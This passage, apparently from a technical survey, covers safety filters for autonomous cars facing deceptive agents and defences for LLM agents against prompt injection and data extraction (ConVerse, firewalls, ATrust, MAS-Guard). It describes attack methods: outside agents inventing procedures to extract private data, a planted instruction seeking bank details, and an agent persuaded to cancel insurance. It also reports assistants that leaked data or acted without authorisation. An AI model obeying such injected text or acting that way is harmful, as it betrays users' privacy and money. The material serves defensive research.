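Game theorists have studied when such concealment is useful. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) analyses two attackers who run for a target while a turret tries to turn towards each of them before they arrive. The turret doesn't know the attackers' top speed. From some starting positions, they can force it to guess by moving below that speed.

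*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) finds that, in a related game, attackers should hide their speed only when they gain by it. Once they have secured the advantage, they have to speed up, or the defender could still change its strategy and recover.

In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) prove that a similar pattern holds for a broader class of games. In any equilibrium, both types of the informed player move identically until some moment, which may be the start or end of the game, and differently after it. One example is a chase in which the pursuer doesn't know along which of two axes the evader moves better. The pursuer is far more agile at first, but the evader gains the advantage about halfway through. The evader does best by concealing its type for part of the chase. The more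 abrupt the change in agility, the closer to the halfway point the evader should reveal its type.

Harmless behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that gains by hiding its type. For example, a counterparty may deal honestly with an LLM assistant until a large payment is due. Games that model this kind of deception assume that the deceiver understands how the other side reasons, which is unlikely for a passing pedestrian but plausible for somebody who has studied the system.

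### Training against a deceptive opponent

The full version of the car example adds the car's steering and nine possible destinations for the person. That makes 18 quantities, too many for an exact solution, so Hu and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, one controlling the car and the other the person. Both networks received the physical situation and the car's belief. At every step, the simulator updated that belief and restricted the person's move to the set inferred to be possible. The person's network could learn to mislead the car, but only with moves in that set.

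In one simulated encounter, the person alternated between typical pedestrian and Segway movements for 4.4 seconds, so the car could not determine which type the person was. The car then turned left, and the person responded by moving in the positive direction, which a Segway rider in this model cannot do. The person therefore had to be a pedestrian, who could move back at no more than 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed safely in front.

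The researchers compared the filter with three other policies. A best-guess policy planned only for the most likely type. A contingency policy guarded against every type above the threshold but did not plan for dropped types to return. A worst-case policy always guarded against all types. The table shows how often each policy failed (hit the person or left the road) in 1,000 simulated encounters with each kind of opponent.

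| Opponent | Best guess | Contingency | Worst case | Belief-space filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, stays in the inferred set | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, may leave the inferred set | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, ignores the car's belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Walks roughly towards a destination | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The belief-space filter did best against three of the four opponents. The worst-case policy would never fail from a safe starting position if its value function were exact, but here the value function was a learned approximation. The policy was also so cautious that it failed or ran out the 10-second time limit in more than half of its encounters against each opponent.

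When the opponent could leave the inferred set, the belief-space filter failed more than four times as often as the worst-case policy. Dropping types had removed protection that the filter turned out to need. This is the main argument against using the filter where somebody has a strong reason to cause a failure.

A simpler version of the example has only five quantities, and the researchers could solve it almost exactly, which separates this problem from learning errors. While the inference hypothesis held, neither the belief-space filter nor the worst-case policy failed in 1,000 trials. The car took 4.7 seconds on average with the filter and 6.3 with the worst-case policy. When the person could also take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, the filter failed in 3.3 percent of trials and the worst-case policy never failed.

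The first row agrees with the failure rates Hu later reported for both filters. Hu also reported completion rates of 99.8 percent with the belief-space filter and 37.6 percent with the worst-case filter, but seems to have counted only time-outs as incomplete. The 2023 results imply that 94.1 percent of encounters with the belief-space filter and 15.4 percent with the worst-case filter ended both safely and on time.

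The filter can sometimes recover from a wrong belief. In another simulation, the car began with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each other destination. The filter dropped those other destinations because they were below its threshold of 0.05. The person crossed and later reversed abruptly, which violated the inference hypothesis, but the filter restored the dropped destinations in time to avoid a collision. The car hit the person under both the best-guess and contingency policies, and stopped until time ran out under the worst-case policy. This was a single scenario, so it does not show how often the filter would recover.

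Hu and colleagues also combined the filter with Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts traffic, and tested the combination at a junction from Waymo's recorded data. The network produces 64 possible paths for the other car, and each path served as a type. The opponent learned to make small deviations that greatly changed the predictions. The belief-space filter avoided a collision, but a planner that relied on each new prediction crashed. They tested only this junction, so it is unclear how well the approach would work elsewhere.

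### Certifying a learned filter

A neural network that approximates *V* has no proof of safety, so a designer has to estimate from trials how often it fails. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, provide a test for this. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of results to limit how often new cases from the same source will go wrong. The test has three steps:

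1. Draw *N* random starting situations from the set that the network considers safe.
2. Simulate each one and count the failures, *k*.
3. Find a failure rate *ε* and an error probability *β* that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true failure rate were *ε*. When this is no more than *β*, the designer can say with confidence 1 − *β* that the true rate is at most *ε*. The remaining risk is that the sample was unusually favourable.

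With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − *ε*)^*N* ≤ *β*. To support a failure rate of at most 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, the designer needs 0.99^*N* ≤ 0.001, which takes 688 clean trials. If one trial fails, the designer needs 920 trials to support the same claim. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 6,905 clean trials, about ten times as many as a limit of 1 percent.

An earlier method could certify only a set in which no trial had failed. Lin and Bansal show that allowing a few failures can enlarge the certified set. In their simulation of three cars that must avoid one another, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent increased the set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81. A designer can decide whether the larger set is worth the extra risk.

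### Testing where inference is reliable

In June 2026, Hu applied this test to the belief-space filter, sampling the car's initial belief as well as the physical situation. The opponent was a fixed network trained to cause failures. Of 20,000 encounters lasting up to 10 seconds, 438 ended in failure. With *β* set to 0.00001, the test certified a safety level of 97.34 percent.

Most failures occurred when the person did something outside the set the car had inferred. This happened in only 475 encounters, but 338 of them (71 percent) ended in failure. The other 19,525 encounters had 100 failures, a rate of about 0.5 percent.

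The standard way to certify a higher safety level is to accept only situations whose value *V* is further above zero. Raising the required value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7 percent. However, this shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the inference works well, so the filter rejects many safe situations to exclude a few dangerous ones.

Hu instead excludes the situations where inference is likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starting situations predicts whether the person will stay in the inferred set throughout the encounter. Of another 200,000 situations, it rejected 4.67 percent and misclassified 0.92 percent. The situations that pass both this check and the ordinary safety check form what Hu calls the trusted inference region.

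Hu then drew 20,000 starting situations from this region, keeping the required value at 0.1. Of these encounters, 107 failed, which certified a safety level of 99.21 percent, 1.87 percentage points higher than before. Wrong inference still accounted for 101 of the failures, so the classifier had missed some dangerous cases.

Part of this gain comes from leaving out hard cases, so it is fairer to compare how many situations each method has to reject to reach the same certified level. Hu's method also did better on this measure. Its rejection rate was as low as the classifier's own, whereas the standard method had to raise the required value and rejected many more situations.

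At the start of an encounter, the car checks whether it is in the trusted region. If it isn't, it hands control to a human driver or to a more conservative filter that is certified for that situation. Either option needs to work at short notice. A driver who hasn't been paying attention may not be able to take over when somebody is already crossing the road.

### Opponents unlike those in the sample

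The certificate applies to encounters like those in the sample, with the same fixed opponent. Hu argues that the test is still useful because the opponent was trained to exploit the filter, so less aggressive people should not cause failures more often. That is plausible for most pedestrians. But a different hostile opponent might find a weakness that this one missed, and the certificate does not limit how often that opponent could cause a failure.

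In the 2023 results, the filter's failure rate rose from 5.7 to 36.4 percent when the deceptive person was free to leave the inferred set, so a low failure rate against one opponent may not carry over to another. These figures don't contradict Hu's certificate, because the trials were not limited to certified situations. The test also doesn't cover types missing from the model, such as a cyclist who can ride at 6 m/s in the positive direction.

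The certified rate is also an average over starting situations. A filter that always failed in 0.5 percent of them and never in the rest could pass with the same score as one whose failures were spread evenly. Anyone who could choose the starting situation could make the first filter fail every time.

The filter can also change the encounters it has to handle. The theorem assumes that this does not happen, but people may respond to a more cautious car by stepping out more often, as Millard-Ball predicted. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and proposes repeating the calibration as the controller and the other agents adjust to each other. In simulations with two and three agents, this gave success rates up to 9.6 percent better than other conformal methods. The study gives conditions under which the process converges, but they depend on a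 model of how the other agents respond, so the designer still needs an assumption about those agents.

Finally, the car may be wrong about where the other agent is. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) notes that earlier safety games with beliefs about an opponent's type do not explicitly account for such errors. Its method includes the robot's estimated position and the uncertainty of that estimate in the game, and treats surprising measurements as moves by an adversary. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard filter treated the estimates as correct. However, the guarantee limits the risk at each moment rather than over a whole journey. A 1 percent risk at each of 100 moments could mean a total risk anywhere from 1 percent, if the same journeys are unsafe at every moment, to 100 percent, if every journey is unsafe at exactly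 one moment.

### When a person stops behaving as modelled

An older approach avoids the need for a complete list of types by estimating how well a single model fits the person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, model somebody who walks towards a known goal and usually, but not always, takes the most direct route. The probability of an action *u* is

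$$P(u\mid x)=\frac{e^{\kappa Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\kappa Q(x,u')}}$$

Here *Q* is higher for actions that keep the total walking distance short, and *κ* is the robot's confidence in the model. When *κ* is high, the forecast is a narrow path to the goal, and when *κ* is near zero, the forecast spreads out because every direction is almost equally likely. The robot assigns a probability to each of several values of *κ* and updates these probabilities after every step the person takes.

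Suppose a person far from the goal can take a 1 m step forwards, backwards or to either side. A sideways step adds about 1 m to the total distance and a backward step adds 2 m. With *κ* at 10, the model gives a particular sideways step a probability of about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 4 when *κ* is 0.05. If the robot starts with even odds between these two values, one forward step raises the probability of the higher value to 79 percent. One sideways step lowers it to 0.02 percent, so the robot immediately widens its forecast.

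Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying among them. In one test, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The robot that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with *κ* fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer and took longer to reach their goals. In another test, people walked to an unknown goal. All three robots kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster. When people walked straight to a known goal, the methods performed about equally well.

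Because the simulation replayed recorded walks, the people in it could not react to the drone. The planner also used the highest collision risk at any one moment as the risk for the whole path, which is an underestimate, and relied on frequent replanning to compensate.

Between observations, the method moves its probabilities back towards equal, so that older evidence counts for less. In the Segway example, this would shorten the delay after a long imitation. It would also make the car more cautious around real pedestrians, because the monitor would need continued evidence that they were pedestrians.

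Computing speed limited these methods in practice, because the robot has to recompute its forecast as its confidence changes. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) computes the person's possible positions in advance for different confidence levels, so the robot only has to look them up. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates many possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor, producing 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Lu, Bui and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations had to use slow robots and at most two people, whereas their robot moved among several people with different goals.

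*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into a monitor for cars. Its model allows for drivers who respond to the car, either by leading or by giving way. While a driver behaves as modelled, the monitor guards only against likely actions. As the driver's behaviour fits the model less well, the monitor guards against more actions, until it returns to the full worst-case set.

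The monitor was tested on a simulated car joining a roundabout, with 20 encounters for each kind of driver. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the monitor took control.

| Other driver | Worst-case monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. The confidence-aware monitor intervened much less than the worst-case monitor when the driver was predictable, and almost as often when the driver ignored the car. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate but kept the model, the collision rate with the driver who ignored the car rose to 25 percent. When they kept the confidence estimate but used a model of a driver who never reacts, the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor, even with a cooperative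 driver. Avoiding collisions with fewer interventions therefore required both a realistic model and a way to detect when it was wrong.

This monitor recalculates its safe set as its confidence changes, but each calculation treats the current belief as fixed. Unlike the belief-space filter, it does not account for what it will learn later or for an opponent who tries to mislead it. A driver could cooperate until the monitor had narrowed the set of actions it guards against, and then take an action outside that set.

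Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did. The least conservative version of their monitor used the actual range of the other driver's actions over the next two seconds, but drivers sometimes entered situations that even this version would have forbidden. It still guarded against any action in that range that could cause a collision, although real drivers generally act to avoid one.

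## Filtering messages from outside agents to an LLM agent

A driver can surprise a monitor only by braking, accelerating or steering, and a designer can list those moves and calculate their effects. An outside agent interacts with an LLM assistant by sending text, which changes the monitor's problem in two ways.

First, there are too many possible messages to search, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Second, a message can change how the governed agent makes decisions, whereas a van that blocks a car's path can't rewrite the car's planner. An LLM receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it may obey a sentence in a hotel quote as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary persuasion can also change the agent's decisions, without any hidden instruction.

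A monitor that tries to detect manipulative messages has to recognise every possible phrasing, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. The alternative is to limit what the outside agent can send. The designer can then keep the worst-case assumption about that agent, because it has few options. Suppose a hotel quote may contain only a price, a star rating from 1 to 5, one of five room types, one of three cancellation policies, and a yes or no for breakfast. Apart from the price, there are 150 possible quotes, and none of them is an instruction.

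### The ConVerse benchmark

The benchmark *ConVerse* tests what happens without such limits. It covers travel planning, home buying and insurance, with four fictional users in each domain. Each user has a file of emails, appointments, and medical and financial records. One LLM acts as the user's assistant. It can search the file and use tools, for example to send an email or cancel a policy. A second LLM plays the service provider, and a third simulates the user's file and tools.

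The outside agent does its job while pursuing an improper aim. In the benchmark conversations that were examined closely, it first gave useful recommendations or priced a whole itinerary, then made its improper request around the second or third turn. It usually cited some standard procedure, and the assistants never asked for proof that the procedure existed.

Of the 864 attacks, 611 seek private information, which falls into three groups:

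- **Unrelated:** the provider has no use for it, such as an employer's details during holiday planning.
- **Related but private:** it concerns the task, but the provider doesn't need it, such as the dates of past trips.
- **Related and useful:** the provider needs it in less detail. An estate agent may need to know that a home should have room for guests, but not which relatives visit, how often and from where.

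The other 253 are security attacks, meant to make the assistant act against the user's wishes. Most are meant to make it buy things the user doesn't want, and the rest to make it cancel the user's plans or misuse the user's email.

Each attack comes with a prepared answer key. For privacy attacks, GPT-5 checks whether the assistant's messages contain the private passages listed in the key. For useful data, the key also gives an acceptable, less detailed version. For security attacks, GPT-5 checks the final plan for the unwanted purchase or the tool-use log for the unauthorised action. The benchmark also measures how many required parts the plan includes and how well the chosen options suit the user.

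Without protection, GPT-5 failed in 85 percent of privacy attacks and 60 percent of security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 11 percent of security attacks but 73 percent of privacy attacks. In the insurance domain, it gave away useful data in too much detail in 94 percent of attempts and gave away unrelated data in 58 percent.

In one insurance conversation, the user had asked for an assessment of their sports cover and ways to improve it. The outside agent presented cancelling the cover as a way to avoid paying twice once a new policy began. The assistant cancelled it before securing a replacement and without checking that the new policy covered climbing and diving.

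These models date from 2025, but more capable models may have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked much less than GPT-5 but also completed less of the task. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, among seven models with downloadable weights, the more capable ones leaked more. Leakage also rose by up to three times when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one.

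### Turning a message into fields

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues put two filters around the assistant. The first, the Language Converter Firewall, handles incoming messages. Abdelnabi and Gomaa also helped create the benchmark.

In their example, a travel company's agent offers two Berlin hotels for 15 to 18 March. One has four stars and costs €145 a night with breakfast, and the other has three stars and costs €89. The agent praises the first hotel's spa. It then remarks that the traveller works in technology, asks for the employer's name in order to find a corporate discount of 15 to 20 percent, and asks about the traveller's usual budget. The firewall processes this message in four steps:

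1. An LLM converts the message into named fields, such as "price per night". At this stage the fields still include the request for the employer's name and a note about the discount.
2. An ordinary program compares each field with a fixed list for travel planning. It keeps the dates, prices and star ratings, because their names are on the list and their values are valid. It deletes the employer request and the discount note, because the list has no such fields. The budget question survives as a plain "yes" in a field for budget confirmation.
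3. The program replaces free text with labels. The hotels become "hotel_1" and "hotel_2", so an attacker can't hide an instruction in a hotel's name.
4. The assistant reads only the remaining fields. If it chooses hotel_1, the program restores the real name in the outgoing reply.

The protection comes mainly from the second and third steps. The LLM in the first step reads the attacker's words and might obey them, but its output still has to pass a program that does not interpret language. This program can catch only invalid fields and values, although Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it catches any error the LLM makes. For example, it would accept the wrong price if the LLM copied €145 as €45.

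### Reducing the user's data

To answer the remaining budget question, the assistant looks in the user's file. Before the retrieved data reaches the assistant, it passes through the second filter, the Data Abstraction Firewall, where an LLM rewrites it according to rules for travel planning. This LLM receives neither the outside agent's messages nor the assistant's query, so the outside agent cannot influence it.

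Suppose the traveller is Carlos Silva, a fictional father whom Abdelnabi and colleagues use to illustrate this filter.

| In the file | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Carlos, 45, managing director at TechCorp; wife, 42; children, 16 and 12 | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
| Full home address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| €8,000 for this trip; amounts of recent purchases | €8,000 for this trip |
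| Medical checkups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| Passport number; brother's phone number | Nothing |

The assistant can now reply that the budget for this trip is €8,000. Even if a later message got past the first filter and persuaded the assistant to name the employer, the assistant could not do so, because it never received the name. Checking the assistant's outgoing messages would offer weaker protection, because the outside agent's messages may already have influenced the text being checked.

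The rules also withhold information that a booking eventually needs. An airline may require the passport number, for example, which the user or a separate program would have to supply at the end. The payment system in the November flight demonstration similarly handled a card number that the agent never saw.

### What the two filters achieved

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran all the attacks with and without the filters. The table gives averages over the three domains. The last column shows how much of the required plan the assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

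| Assistant | Privacy failures | Security failures | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% → 10.2% | 60.4% → 3.4% | 96.6% → 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% → 16.8% | 10.7% → 4.2% | 96.3% → 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% → 10.2% | 23.9% → 1.0% | 82.8% → 92.9% |

With the filters, the assistants also chose options that suited the users slightly better. For GPT-5, the average rating during privacy attacks rose from 7.99 to 8.35 out of 10. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the filters helped by removing irrelevant detail and distracting attempts at manipulation. But GPT-5 also left more parts of the plan unfinished with the filters. All these scores come from conversations with an attacking agent, so they don't measure how much the filters would worsen results for a user when the outside agent is honest.

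When each filter was tested alone with GPT-5 on travel tasks, the message filter prevented more failures than the data filter, even for privacy. The message filter reduced privacy failures from 89 to 21 percent, the data filter reduced them to 29 percent, and both together reduced them to 8 percent. An assistant that never receives an improper request is less likely to reveal the information. Under security attacks, the failure rate was 1 percent with the message filter alone and 3 percent with both filters, a difference within the margin of error.

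The researchers also compared their system with an older approach that either passes each item of data in full or blocks it. With the older approach, 67 percent of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 5.5 percent with the two filters. This gap overstates the advantage of reducing detail, because the older approach had no message filter and the test used the two travel users whose conversations had supplied the rules. The data filter's own failure rate of 29 percent, measured on all four travel users, is a fairer comparison and still much lower than 67 percent.

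An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the rules from conversation logs for two of the four users in each domain. It derived the list of permitted fields from ordinary conversations alone, because attack logs could have added fields that only an attacker needs. For the data rules, it compared ordinary conversations with 38 attacks to learn what a provider needs and what an attacker asks for. The field lists have 112 to 217 entries.

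The rules worked almost as well for new users. GPT-5's privacy failure rate on travel tasks was 6.4 percent for the users the rules were based on and 9.1 percent for the two new users. However, the attacks on the new users came from the same benchmark, and the outside agent had the same range of offers. A real travel company might need to send something that never came up in the logs, such as a warning about a rail strike, and the program would delete it.

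### When the filter discards something useful

Filtering also removed useful content from the Berlin message: the mention of a spa and a discount that may have been genuine. Because the assistant sees only "hotel_1", it can't use anything it knows about that hotel's reputation. A designer can add a field for spas, but nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need to read for more open-ended tasks.

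*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a case in which a filter removes useful content along with an attack, leading to a wrong payment. A user has $1,810 in the bank and asks an agent to send Alice everything except the money for the electricity bill. The bill is $156.90, so Alice should get $1,653.10. The electricity company's web page contains the form for retrieving the bill, but also a planted instruction to hand over the user's bank details. One filter, PIGuard, detected the attack and removed the whole page, including the form. The agent then guessed that the bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710. The attacker gained nothing, but the user no longer had enough money to pay the bill.

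Zhang and Lu's own filter, ATrust, extends the boundary as the task proceeds:

1. It starts with a list of trusted information that contains only the user's request.
2. When a tool returns some text, a small LLM splits it into pieces. It labels each piece as related or unrelated to the task, in the light of everything already on the list.
3. The filter condenses the related pieces and adds them to the list. It leaves out the rest, whether harmful or not.
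4. The agent uses the longer list to choose its next action.

In the electricity example, ATrust kept the form and dropped the planted instruction, and the agent sent the correct amount.

They tested the filter on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attacks. Its web pages and emails often contain both malicious instructions and instructions that the agent has to follow to complete the task. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o.

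| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 51.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

CaMeL derives its rules mainly from the user's original request. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. ATrust let through slightly more attacks than the other filters, but the agent completed more tasks than with no defence. But on AgentDojo, an easier benchmark, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 55 percent of tasks under attack with ATrust and 61 percent without it.

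To test what the growing list contributes, Zhang and Lu kept the labelling model but froze the list so that it contained only the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 46.2 to 42.6 percent, while the share of successful attacks rose from 3.6 to 14.0 percent. The growing list therefore improved security more than usefulness, although its purpose was to save information that other filters discard. A record of the task's progress seems to help the filter detect content that doesn't belong in the task.

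ATrust lacks the firm guarantee that a fixed list of fields provides, because an LLM trained on 1,030 examples decides what is relevant and no simple program checks its decisions. When Zhang and Lu strengthened the attacks, in one case by targeting these decisions, the success rate rose from 3.6 percent to between 8 and 12 percent, compared with 50 percent for the undefended agent. A harmful piece that gets onto ATrust's list also becomes evidence for judging the next piece, so one mistake could lead to others, as when an opponent misleads a robot that is inferring the opponent's type.

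The design also assumes that service providers are honest and that attackers only plant text on their platforms. If a travel company is the attacker, it can easily make its false claims relevant to the trip.

### Checking agents from inside and from outside

A monitor can do more with an agent whose software it can access. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Oracle, calls an agent instrumentable if a developer can attach checks that run before it reads a message or takes an action. With an opaque agent, such as another company's service, the developer can only exchange messages. The traveller's assistant would normally be instrumentable and the travel company's agent opaque.

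| | Agent fitted with checks | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from the agent | Can inspect and block them | Can inspect and block them |
| Results from the agent's own tools | Can inspect them before the agent reads them | Cannot see them |
| Actions with the agent's own tools | Can block them or ask the user first | Cannot see or stop them |
| Corrupted memory | Can catch some of its effects before the agent acts | Can catch only effects that appear in messages |

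The framework runs three tests on an agent fitted with checks. One looks for injected instructions in the user's messages, and another looks for them in tool results. The third tests whether an action that would change something, such as sending an email, fits what the user wanted.

The rules for messages between agents apply to both kinds. The developer writes a charter for each agent that sets out its role, capabilities, allowed message formats and the content its messages may not contain. A separate configuration lists which agents may contact each other. Ordinary code checks the contacts and formats, and an LLM judges the content.

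In the paper's example, one agent retrieves statistics from a database and another emails a summary. The code can stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly, and the LLM can stop a summary from going to anyone the user hasn't authorised.

For an opaque agent, the charter only determines which messages the monitor lets through. It is not a mutual commitment like the one between cars with shields, because the travel company has not agreed to anything.

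Each check leads to one of four decisions: allow the event, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. If the checks disagree, the monitor applies the strictest decision. Asking the user suits ambiguous cases, such as a hotel that costs slightly more than planned. Feedback helps only if the agent has a reason to cooperate.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the framework on six benchmarks with three agent models. The framework cut the rate of successful attacks from 27–31 percent to 4–9 percent, with no meaningful loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

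One variant, tested with GPT-5.6-Terra, removed the checks inside the agents and kept only those on messages and contacts. This resembles a system made up of opaque agents. Overall, 22 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.8 percent for the full framework and 27 percent with no protection. That average hides a sharp division. More than half of the attacks come from two benchmarks with a single agent, where the danger lies mostly in what the agent reads from its own tools and documents, and the outer checks hardly helped there. On three of the four benchmarks with several agents, they did nearly all the work:

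| Benchmark | No protection | Outer checks only | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On the fourth, the model resisted nearly every attack without help. These results suggest that a traveller's monitor can protect the assistant reasonably well from another agent's messages without access to that agent. The assistant still needs its own checks against harmful text in the web pages and files it reads.

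The outer checks cannot show what an opaque agent does with the information it receives. If the travel company's agent passes a passport number to somebody else, the monitor may never find out and cannot undo it, so it has to decide whether to let the number through before it is sent. Kachuee and colleagues also assume that every message passes through infrastructure the developer controls and can trust. If the assistant could reach the travel company by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the checks on messages would not apply.

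### False statements in valid fields

A filter can check the form of a statement much more easily than its truth. If the travel company offers a four-star hotel at €145 with free cancellation, every field is valid even if the hotel has two stars and doesn't refund cancellations. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their filter may worsen the problem, because an assistant that never sees the pushy language around a fake offer has fewer reasons to doubt it.

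Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, restrict what can reach the acting LLM even further. A separate LLM reads the untrusted text and can send the acting LLM only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping example, each product review is reduced to two numbers: how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. They report that no prompt injection succeeded in any of their three test applications. But a seller who posts fifty fake reviews can still produce fifty high scores, and the paper explicitly leaves misleading information out of scope.

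The monitor needs evidence from another source to catch a false statement. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. These checks would catch crude lies, but the traveller might discover a plausible lie about the cancellation terms only when trying to cancel. Trade has long had other remedies for dishonest sellers, such as reputation and legal liability, that don't depend on filtering messages.

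In about three-quarters of the security failures that remained with both filters, the outside agent offered genuine products or add-ons that the user did not need, and the assistant accepted them. Most of these failures were in insurance. The filter can't reject such offers because they have the same form as useful ones. A firm budget helps only if the extras exceed it.

The remaining quarter were the assistant's own mistakes. In one case, the user asked it to tell a manager about some days off, and it included details of the holiday. A filter between the two agents cannot prevent this, because the outside agent had no part in it. A check on the assistant's own actions, like the one in MAS-Guard, might prevent it.

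Most of the remaining privacy failures involved too much detail. For example, an assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where the benchmark allowed only "high-risk adventure activities". Tighter rules could fix many of these cases, but rules for single items don't cover what the items reveal together. The Silvas' filtered file still shows a family of four from the Paris area with a wheelchair user, a strawberry allergy and two unavailable dates. Suppose 100,000 families travel from that area, one in 50 includes a wheelchair user and one in 200 includes someone with the allergy. If the two are unrelated, about ten families fit both descriptions, and the dates could single out one of them.

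*CAMP* (2026) addresses this problem by judging each disclosure together with everything the user has already revealed in the session. This requires a record of earlier disclosures, which Abdelnabi and colleagues deliberately left out of their data filter. If such a record were added, the filter would stay isolated only if the outside agent could not access the record.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the necessary data and disappears when the task is done. A manipulated temporary agent therefore cannot carry hidden instructions into the next task. However, an outside party such as a travel company can keep everything it learned and combine it with what the next temporary agent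 reveals.

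## Letting an agent deal with unknown trading partners

A message filter can check the form of a hotel's offer, but not whether the hotel will honour the booking. If the traveller's assistant has never dealt with the hotel's agent, the monitor has no record of that agent's behaviour to judge it by. Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents deal with unknown agents to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems. Good behaviour is weak evidence because an adversary can fake it, and the evidence builds up only over many interactions.

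LLM agents also seem poor at recognising liars. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find the deceivers among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70 percent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study they cite, one persuasive adversary in a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results support caution, but they come from games and debates and don't measure how often a stranger in a market will cheat.

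### A narrow agent or a general one

An organisation can keep its agent away from strangers altogether. If it doesn't, Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs.

One option is a narrow agent with so few permitted actions that it can't do serious harm. Suppose a shop's refund agent can only look up an order and return the price paid to the original card. Whatever a customer's agent tells it, the worst result is one undeserved refund. The shop loses flexibility, since the agent can't arrange a replacement from another branch or settle an unusual complaint. Reid and colleagues recommend this design for simple tasks that are done in large numbers. A travel assistant built this way could compare fares and hold a refundable room, but it couldn't replan the trip after a cancelled flight.

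The other option is a general agent that finds and checks its partners through shared identity registries and reputation systems. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities each run a part of it. The agent can do far more, but its safety depends on infrastructure that its owner doesn't control and that attackers can target. Most of this infrastructure is immature, and it covers only those who choose to join. For example, a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does the same for agents that people run on their own computers.

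Reid and colleagues advise a general agent to keep treating its partners as untrusted even when it meets them through such a system. A registry entry gives the monitor more information about a stranger but does not justify dropping the worst-case assumption.

### How agents choose among strangers

Simulated markets show what can go wrong when agents choose their own trading partners. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which every customer and business has an LLM agent. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches the listings, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one.

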